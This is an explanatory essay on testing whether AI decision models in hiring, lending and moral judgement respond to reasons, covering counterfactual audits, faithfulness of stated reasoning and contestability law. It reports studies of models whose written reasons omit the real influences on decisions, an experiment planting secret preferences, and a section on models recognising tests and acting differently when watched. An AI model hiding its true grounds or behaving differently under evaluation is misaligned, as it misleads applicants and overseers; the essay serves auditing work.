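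The program reports a detail if its effect is too large to be due to chance and the model cites it in at most 30% of its responses to pairs where its decision flipped. To test the program, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour certain applicants. The program found 85% of these planted preferences.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Most of the models had preferences for women and for ethnic minorities that did not appear in their stated reasons, typically of 2 to 6 percentage points. The program also found preferences that earlier studies had not looked for. For example, Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 points more often when the applicant wrote in a formal tone. The researchers leave it to users to judge which of these details are acceptable grounds for a decision.

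Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with about 90 more flips in their favour than against them among 2,500 pairs. In the model's reasoning for one pair with identical financial details, the applicant's debts were too serious a concern in one version and were outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. The model reacted to something irrelevant, and the difference in its reasoning is also evidence against receptivity. Debt is a reason for caution, but its stated importance changed with the applicant's religion, which makes as little sense as Eric's attitude to ticket prices.

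The method has two weaknesses. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the formula, so a model that favoured men for half the jobs and women for the other half could show no effect. Matton and colleagues' measure would detect this because it ignores direction. The program also counts a detail as mentioned even if the model's reasoning dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' backgrounds and called them irrelevant to the loan. If such a detail changed the decision anyway, the reasoning would be false, but the program would not report it.

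### Hints and predictions

Another way to test stated reasons is to add a hint that points towards a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic applied this test to reasoning models, which are trained to write out their thinking before they answer. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint in 39% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and found a rate of 74.8%. It lists several likely causes of the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the new study accepted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement.

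So a percentage from one such test is weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general. Comparing models on the same test is more informative. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the hints that influenced them much more often than non-reasoning models do.

Hints also stop working as models improve, because better models are less easily swayed by them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

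(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, so the score is 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the models scored between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations also helped about 2 to 4 points more than other models' explanations of the same answers. Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that models know something about their own decisions that an outside observer doesn't.

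Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do if driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it would not take active measures when the number of deaths was equal. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve, again choosing the option that killed the men. If it had followed its stated principle, it would have driven on both times. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas of this kind, where the average score was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

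Explanations may also help less outside such orderly cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at mistakes and odd behaviour in response to open-ended requests, and found that two Qwen models' explanations didn't help other models predict what the Qwen models would do. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes training for faithfulness more directly, by rewarding a model for mentioning a factor if and only if changing that factor flips its decision.

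Prediction tests mainly provide evidence about how a model would respond in nearby cases, including those where its answer would stay the same. They don't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. For example, the explanation "because she is a Capricorn" could predict a model's answers very well if the model relies on astrology.

### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A rejected applicant could ask a language model what would have changed its decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether seven models could answer such questions correctly. Because there is no natural measure of distance between texts, they used descriptions built from two to four features, such as the size of a house and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They asked each model for its prediction on every possible combination, up to 1,936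 per data set, so they knew where its decisions changed. Then they asked the model for a counterfactual and checked it in a new conversation.

When the researchers asked for any change that would flip the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. When they asked OpenAI's o3 how a house would have to differ for the model to predict a price above $1.5 million, it often chose the biggest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little to flip the prediction. On the income data, the share of counterfactuals that flipped it fell from 97% with the first request to 36% with the second. Across all the data, the models found the smallest change that worked 3% of the time with the first request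 and 15% with the second.

When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed with every wording, so random variation doesn't explain these failures.

Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models' edits flip their own predictions more often, while the edited texts stay close to the originals. Their edits also overlapped more with the parts of the text that people had marked as reasons for the answer. But an edited text can stay close to the original and still change more than it needs to. Mayne and colleagues could measure this because they knew the smallest change that would flip the prediction.

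A model can state a wrong counterfactual and still respond to reasons. If a bank's model writes that an applicant needed €5,000 more income when the true figure is €12,000, its decision still depends on income. People can also be wrong about what would have changed their minds. But the applicant needs to be able to rely on the figure, so the bank should test any counterfactual the model writes before sending it.

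### Moral considerations and moral verdicts

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, published in Nature in 2026 by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to think about such tests when the decision is a moral one. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them for morally appropriate reasons. Tests that check only answers run into what they call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

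*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further problems from the proposal. Moral judgements depend on many interacting considerations, and models can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints instead of one stable one. Both problems make counterfactual tests harder to interpret. A fact that counts against an action in one case may count for it in another, as debt did in the loan example. If changing a detail changes the verdict, the model may have switched moral viewpoints instead of responding to the detail.

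One way to test for receptivity is to ask a model which features of a case matter morally, then check whether its answer changes after adding irrelevant material. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues ran this test in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), using 1,000 invented cases and eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They added irrelevant details to each case, or put an emotional story or an unrelated conversation before it. They then used embeddings to compare the model's lists of morally relevant features for the original and altered versions, with a similarity of 1 meaning a complete match.

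The average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases had a similarity of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. Under several conditions, a much weaker model scored close to the level of unrelated cases, so the test can detect failures.

Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could give similar lists by writing the same generic list for every case. Their comparison partly guards against this, since such a model's lists for unrelated cases would also be nearly identical. But the pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require includes noticing when a reason is gone. Testing this would require removing a morally relevant fact and checking that it disappears from the list. Even then, the test would show only which facts the model identifies as relevant, not whether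 its decisions depend on them.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested the verdicts themselves, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model rewrote the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the new versions and agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict. The table shows how often the verdicts of four models changed.

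| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs of the same post did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| A small detail, or one sentence added or removed | 7.5% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate message for the model | 22.5% |
| No instruction to give a verdict, only the post | 55.0% |

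Small irrelevant details changed verdicts no more often than running the same post again did. But verdicts often changed when the researchers retold the story in a plain first-person account or in the third person instead of the forum's usual style, or when they asked for the verdict in a different way. The facts of the conflict stayed the same, so these changes gave the models no reason to reach a different verdict. Four reasoning models, tested on a smaller sample, changed 19.4% of their verdicts and weren't clearly more stable.

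Some of this instability may be harmless, because two different verdicts can both be reasonable when the reasons don't settle who is to blame. Kozlovski argues that this is common in serious decisions. Edits to the post changed a model's first verdict 54% of the time when it was that nobody was at fault, compared with 9% when it was that the other person was at fault. But 58% of the changes caused by edits altered whether the narrator was to blame at all, which matters to someone who asks for advice.

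In other versions, the researchers added remarks that might count as evidence. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine made her anxious. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. His confidence doesn't change what he did, although someone might take it as a sign of his attitude towards her. If a narrator adds that most people think he overreacted, their opinion could be a reason to judge him differently, so a tester can't simply count a changed verdict as an error.

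These results show that verdicts depend on things that are not reasons. To find out whether they also depend on reasons, a tester would have to change a fact that clearly matters. For example, if the girlfriend had asked him to remind her about caffeine, there would be much less reason to blame him for questioning her.

The two studies might suggest, but do not establish, that models are good at recognising moral considerations and worse at acting on them, like Thomas, who knew that he should go to the airport. The studies used different models and different cases, and Kilov and colleagues did not change the point of view. Comparing receptivity with reactivity would require asking the same model for its list of considerations and its verdict on the same case, then changing the case and asking for both again.

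### When a model suspects a test

Holding the mechanism fixed, as Fischer and Ravizza's test requires, is harder for a language model than it seemed for a loan model. A language model's weights stay fixed between questions, as a loan model's do, but they can produce different behaviour depending on what the text suggests about the situation. If the model responds differently to an apparent test than to a real application, the test may examine a process that doesn't run when the bank uses the model.

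In their study of explanations, Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised an evaluation, and warned that this could distort future results. They cite a 2025 report in which Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

Suspicion can make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a model favours women by 5 percentage points in real applications but treats men and women equally whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects 80% of the test cases, the measured gap will be

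0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 point

The gaps that Karvonen and Marks found only with realistic instructions would fit this pattern. But they did not check whether the models suspected anything, and the added details could have changed the decisions in other ways.

Reading the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test helps only if the model writes its suspicions down, and the 63 flipped résumés show that the reasoning can leave out something that affects the decision. Making the test hard to recognise is safer. A bank could take real applications, change one detail in each, and submit the original and changed versions separately, with the same instructions it uses every day.

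A tester can also check whether signs of a test affect the model's decisions by adding them to half of the applications, for example in a sentence saying that researchers will review the answers. A careful loan officer might check her arithmetic again if she knew someone was watching, but being watched is no reason to approve or refuse a loan. If approvals change when the signs appear, the model is responding to something other than the applicant.

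## Tests that start from the reasons instead of the nearest flip

The tester decides in advance what to change and what should happen, so there is no need to search for the nearest flip. For example, the tester can add a sentence about researchers to a loan application, which should make no difference, and check that the decision stays the same. The tester can also change something that should matter, such as the applicant's ability to repay, and check that the decision changes as it should.

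### The procedure

For a hiring model, the procedure has five steps.

1. List the facts that should affect who gets an interview, such as experience and a valid licence, and write down what each should do to the decision.
2. List the facts that should not affect it, such as sex and ethnicity, together with details that could reveal them, such as names.
3. Take a varied set of applications and change each fact across its whole range, without stopping at the first flip.
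4. Change facts in combination. An expired nursing licence may cancel the value of any amount of experience, and two forbidden facts may matter only together.
5. Record where the decision changes and in which direction. If the model gives a score, record how far the score moves too.

A company has to write the lists before it sees the results. Otherwise it can leave out an awkward fact, much as it can cherry-pick a counterfactual explanation.

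A forbidden fact can greatly lower someone's score without changing the decision if that person was far above the threshold, so scores are worth recording. A more general measure is the Sobol' index, which estimates how much one input contributes to changes in a model's output. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) compares the index for other inputs in a credit-scoring task before and after changing gender. If another input becomes much more or less influential, changing gender has also altered how the model treats that input.

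### Contrast sets and checklists

Natural language processing researchers developed two forerunners of this procedure in 2020, when models matched people on many standard tests but failed on simple variations of the same questions.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a practice from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at its code. Their method, CheckList, is a table with a row for each ability a model should have, such as understanding negation, and a column for each of three kinds of test. The first kind uses simple examples with known answers. The second, an invariance test, makes a change that should not affect the answer, and the third, a directional test, makes a change that should move the answer a certain way. Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive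 or negative. Google's program changed its answer in 20.8% of cases when they changed only the place names in tweets sent to airlines. When they added a phrase such as "You are lame", it rated 34.6% of the tweets as noticeably more positive.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test questions, usually in ways that changed the correct answer. An expert might turn a negative film review into a positive one by rewriting a few phrases. The edited versions of one question form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. Models did up to 25% worse on the edited questions than on the originals, although the experts had not designed the edits to make models fail.

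Contrast sets are almost the opposite of adversarial examples, because the experts edited examples to change the right answer and checked whether the model's answer changed too. Gardner and colleagues advised against consulting a model while writing the edits, because the test would then reflect that model's quirks. They also noted that a contrast set can reveal errors in a model's decision boundary but can't confirm that the boundary is correct, since nobody can write out every nearby case.

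### Two scores for a hiring model

Suppose an employer wants to interview every candidate with at least three years of experience and nobody with less. Its model has two faults that the employer doesn't know about. It selects white men with only two years of experience, and it rejects everyone with eight years or more. A tester submits 40 otherwise identical applications, one for each combination of zero to nine years of experience, two sexes and two ethnic groups.

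| Years of experience | White man | White woman | Black man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 2 | **Interview** | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 3–7 | Interview | Interview | Interview | Interview |
| 8–9 | **Reject** | **Reject** | **Reject** | **Reject** |

To measure sensitivity, the tester takes each application with less than three years of experience and pairs it with every application from the same group that has three or more. In each pair, the extra experience should turn a rejection into an interview. To measure invariance, the tester pairs applications that have equal experience but differ in sex, ethnicity or both. Both applications in each pair should get the same decision.

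| What differs | Pairs | Pairs with the right result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 84 | 55 | **Sensitivity: 65%** |
| Sex only | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Ethnicity only | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Sex and ethnicity | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Sex, ethnicity or both | 60 | 57 | **Invariance: 95%** |

Of the 29 sensitivity failures, 24 involve candidates with eight or nine years of experience. In two of these, the decision moves the wrong way, since a white man gets an interview with two years of experience but not with eight or nine. A counterfactual explanation could easily miss both faults. For example, a Black woman with two years of experience would learn, correctly, that one more year would have got her an interview.

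All three failures behind the 95% invariance score occur at two years of experience, where half of the six pairs get different decisions. A tester who used only candidates with five years would have reported 100%. A tester who started from the Black woman with two years and changed her sex and ethnicity only separately would also have reported 100%.

The employer needs both scores, and averaging them would be a mistake. A model that rejects every applicant would score 100% on invariance and 0% on sensitivity, which averages to 50%.

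In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a test of this kind. They started from 186 real job advertisements and had two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, write résumés that met each job's requirements. They then added or removed one to three relevant qualifications to make a candidate better or worse, and created equally qualified candidates by rewording a résumé and adding names or awards that signalled race and sex. The models had to pick the better candidate or decline to choose.

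Some models did well on one half of the test and badly on the other. For software engineering jobs, Gemma 3 12B picked the better candidate in 96% of unequal pairs but declined to choose in only 37% of equal ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 72% on unequal pairs and 96% on equal ones, and GPT-5 scored 94% and 98%. A low score on equal pairs doesn't prove that a model used race or sex, since the two résumés also differed in wording and some models may tend not to call ties.

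The results also depended on how much the candidates differed. When they differed by three qualifications, GPT-4o-mini picked the better one in 86% to 97% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. When they differed by only one, the figure fell to between 50% and 59%. A test with only large differences would have made this model look much more responsive than it is. Castleman and colleagues regard high scores as necessary but not sufficient for a sound hiring model, because real candidates differ in subtler ways.

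### How many cases, and which ones

The invented hiring model has so few inputs that 40 applications cover every possible case. Real applications vary in far more ways, so a tester has to use a sample. If n randomly chosen pairs produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 pairs. If 57 of 60 random pairs gave the right result, the true score could plausibly be between 86% and 99%.

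These numbers apply to each conclusion separately. Suppose the employer wants to rule out a 1% failure rate for three changes (sex, ethnicity, and both together), separately for weak, borderline and strong candidates. That makes nine conclusions, each of which needs 300 pairs without a failure, or 2,700 pairs in all.

Tests should include a separate sample of borderline candidates because their decisions flip most easily. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses profiles designed as clear acceptances, borderline cases and clear rejections. In hiring, its main model gave a positive decision to 99.3% of the first group, 50.7% of the second and 0.2% of the third. Changing a name can hardly affect decisions in the first and third groups, so a test of only those cases would find almost nothing. The same model didn't separate the lending and medical triage profiles in this way, so testers have to check that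 their borderline cases are borderline for the model they are testing. They still need a random sample of real applicants to estimate how many people a fault affects.

If a model's answers vary between runs, the tester also needs to know how often its decisions change when the input stays the same. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had four models score 572 CVs seven times each and draw up shortlists of five. In an average run, GPT-6 Luna left out 29.6% of the candidates who made its shortlist when scores were averaged across runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18.3%. JEV, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, left out 2.9%.

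Ul Haq and colleagues then added names or statements that signalled sex, ethnicity or origin. Sol dropped between 4% and 15% of its original top candidates, which is no more than it dropped when nothing changed. An auditor who ran each version once might have mistaken these drops for discrimination. JEV dropped at most 8.2%, but it is so stable that Ul Haq and colleagues could tell that some small effects on its scores were real. Sol and Luna may have biases of the same size that their instability hides.

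How a tester presents the applications also matters. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports how often three models classified a hiring task as a fairness test when choosing from set answers. All three did so every time when the comparison was open. When they saw one application at a time, the rate fell to 10% for Sonnet 5 and 44% for Terra, but only to 96% for Gemini. The prompt may have given the models the idea of a fairness test, so these figures may overstate how often models suspect one on their own. Submitting applications one at a time still seems a sensible precaution, though it may not be enough for every model.

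### Evidence for the person who was refused

An auditor can test a model on thousands of pairs, but a rejected applicant mainly wants to know about one decision. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, argues that explanations are valuable to such people because they are evidence of whether the decision was fair. Positive evidence is a change within the person's control that would have led to a better decision, and negative evidence is a change to an irrelevant attribute, such as race, that would not have.

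Both kinds of evidence vary in strength. Learning that paying off $2,000 of debt would have been enough to get a loan is stronger evidence of fairness than learning that it would have taken $5,000, which is in turn stronger than learning that it would have taken $5,000 and a new career. Negative evidence is stronger when an irrelevant change has less effect on the chance of approval.

Leben's two kinds of evidence resemble sensitivity and invariance, but he selects the positive changes by whether the person could have made them. This criterion follows from liberal egalitarianism, a family of theories on which it is fair to treat people differently only for things they could control. On this view, a bank shouldn't use the education of an applicant's parents even if it helps predict repayment.

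Whether a person can control a feature, however, doesn't determine whether it is relevant to the decision. Novak could have changed his surname, and a worker can't prevent an employer from closing, but only the closure gives a bank a reason to decide differently. Leben mentions an alternative account that selects features by their relevance to the task, which fits a test of reasons-responsiveness better. Someone who holds Leben's own view could still object that a bank that responds to the closure treats the worker unfairly, so a model could pass a test of reasons-responsiveness and fail a test of fairness.

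Leben also replies to the objection that race is too complex to change on its own. He agrees that tests meant to change race alter only the features that best predict it. If the decision stays the same, he takes this as evidence that the whole set of features people call "race" probably played no significant part. How strong the evidence is depends on which features were changed. For example, changing the name but not the postcode would reveal little about a model that relies on postcodes.

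### Contesting a decision and getting a better one next time

Leben thinks that a company owes people evidence about the past decision but not advice about the next one. Huang and Grote make a similar distinction. Someone who seeks recourse wants a better decision in future and usually assumes that the model works properly, whereas someone who contests a decision wants the organisation to review, correct or revoke it. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for this demand.

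The two purposes need different counterfactuals, because the forbidden features that matter for contesting a decision are mostly ones people can't change. Contesting a decision also makes the relationship with the organisation adversarial, because the organisation may prefer that nobody finds its mistake.

Kenji would have got the job if he had been white. He is asking only for a review, so he needs less evidence than he would to overturn the decision. Another year of experience would also have got him the job and was a smaller change by the employer's distance measure, but that has no bearing on whether the employer was allowed to use his race. Huang and Grote require the decision to depend on race robustly enough, but they don't say how to measure this. A tester could make several versions of Kenji's application with slightly different experience and education, change his race in each,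 and count how often the decision changes.

Kyle Behm, whose bipolar disorder may have lowered his score on a personality test, could dispute the lists of reasons that should and shouldn't affect a hiring decision. A test of the hiring model can show that his score changed the decision, but not whether it should have.

In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, as at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have done so if he ate meat. Veganism is a sensible factor in the rating, because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual connection doesn't hold for him. A tester could find this fault by changing diet and diagnosis together, if the model receives the diagnosis and someone knows enough medicine to try it.

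A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. Testing the model is the wrong approach here, because the model may respond perfectly well to the figure it receives. Aisha would discover the mistake if she happened to learn what ratio would have been low enough, since she could calculate that hers was already lower. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could much more easily show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

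### Counting the combined checks

Huang and Grote give the example of a woman who would have got an interview only if she had been both white and a man. The invented hiring model treats a Black woman with two years of experience the same way. To rule out this kind of discrimination, someone has to check combinations of race and gender.

The number of checks depends on how many values each feature can take:

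checks = (values of feature 1 × values of feature 2 × …) − 1

With two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands, there are 2 × 5 × 4 − 1 = 39 checks, because one of the 40 combinations is the person's actual application. Only 8 of the checks change a single feature. Adding a yes-or-no question about disability raises the total to 79. If the model's answers vary from run to run, each check also needs several repetitions.

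### Letting the affected person ask the questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own counterfactuals to the model, a limited number of times, with help from a case worker. The organisation then can't choose which counterfactuals people see, and people can use knowledge only they have, as Behm could with his disorder and his record in earlier jobs. The case worker would know the model, the law and earlier disputes, and could suggest questions a layperson might not think of.

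Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) works out a similar proposal in more detail. People would get 50 queries to the version of the model that made the decision, and a standard set of 10 to 15 would cover the usual protected characteristics. In his example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and the employer would have to justify the difference. A change that shouldn't matter would also be grounds for appeal if it moved someone by more than 15 percentile points, even if it didn't flip the decision.

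Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about automated decisions. In the resolved cases, people who had access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those without it won 1 of 11. He warns that the difference probably doesn't show the effect of access, because people with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win.

Privacy is the main reason to limit queries. Huang and Grote note that someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. But 50 queries would not cover the 79 checks in the example with disability, even without repetitions. Some verdicts would also change by chance. GPT-6 Luna's verdict on an unchanged CV differed from its usual one 5.6% of the time, so 50 queries would produce about three such changes on average, mostly for borderline candidates. A regulator could run the standard combinations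 on the whole model, so that people could use their own queries for facts about themselves.

Gaming is a real risk for queries about details that are easy to invent, such as hobbies. Huang and Grote worry that people who learn how a model works will adjust their applications to suit it, and that the privileged will be best able to do so. But Kenji gains no such advantage from learning that his race changed the decision. A stricter limit on queries about easily faked details would therefore reduce gaming without much harm to people who contest decisions. Organisations can also cheat, by making a model behave better in the testing system than in real use. To counter this, Stewart suggests unannounced audits with unusual changes, and penalties for treating test queries differently.

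Cost is a harder problem, because case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge are expensive. Companies may also object that the queries expose business secrets. Huang and Grote don't say how much cost is acceptable. Their proposal seems easiest to justify for decisions about jobs, homes or medical care, where a mistake can do serious harm.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects that counterfactual explanations make people dependent on whoever decides about them. If a child protection system told parents that they could get their child back by moving house or having mental health treatment, they would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. Parents who could ask their own questions would be less dependent, but they would still learn only how the system responds, not why it should respond that way. Pamuk wants governments to justify whole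 systems by standards that citizens have settled politically. For a public system, the two lists at the start of a test would be a natural place to write down such standards.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European law already gives people some right to this kind of information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of CK, whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

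The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough.

The Court's cautious wording allows national courts to accept counterfactual information, but doesn't require companies to provide it in every case. The Court wrote that the Vienna court hearing the case "could, inter alia, find" it clear enough to tell CK "the extent to which a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court wrote that such an answer "could in particular be appropriate".

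Such an answer could be very useful to CK. If she learned that a different address would have got her the contract, she could challenge the company's use of her address. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the company should disclose which of her data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex. "The extent" also suggests more than a single flip, since the company could report how the result changes as each of these items varies.

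But the Court didn't specify which data the company has to vary, or whether to vary them together. A company could report the effect of age and leave out the address, or change one item at a time and miss an effect that appears only when several change together. The answer also covers only data the company took into account, so it would not reveal a relevant fact that the company never collected, such as a record of paying phone bills on time. It also would not show whether a person's address is an acceptable reason to refuse a phone contract. Mistakes in the data, like the one in Aisha's record, fall under a separate right to see one's own data and check their accuracy.

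CK would also need a way to check whether the answer was true. The expert had recommended giving her a list of scores that the same method had produced in the six months before and after her own. If a company says that information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the Court requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Unlike CK, an authority with that access could ask the company to rerun her case with a different address, age and sex, changed separately and in combination.
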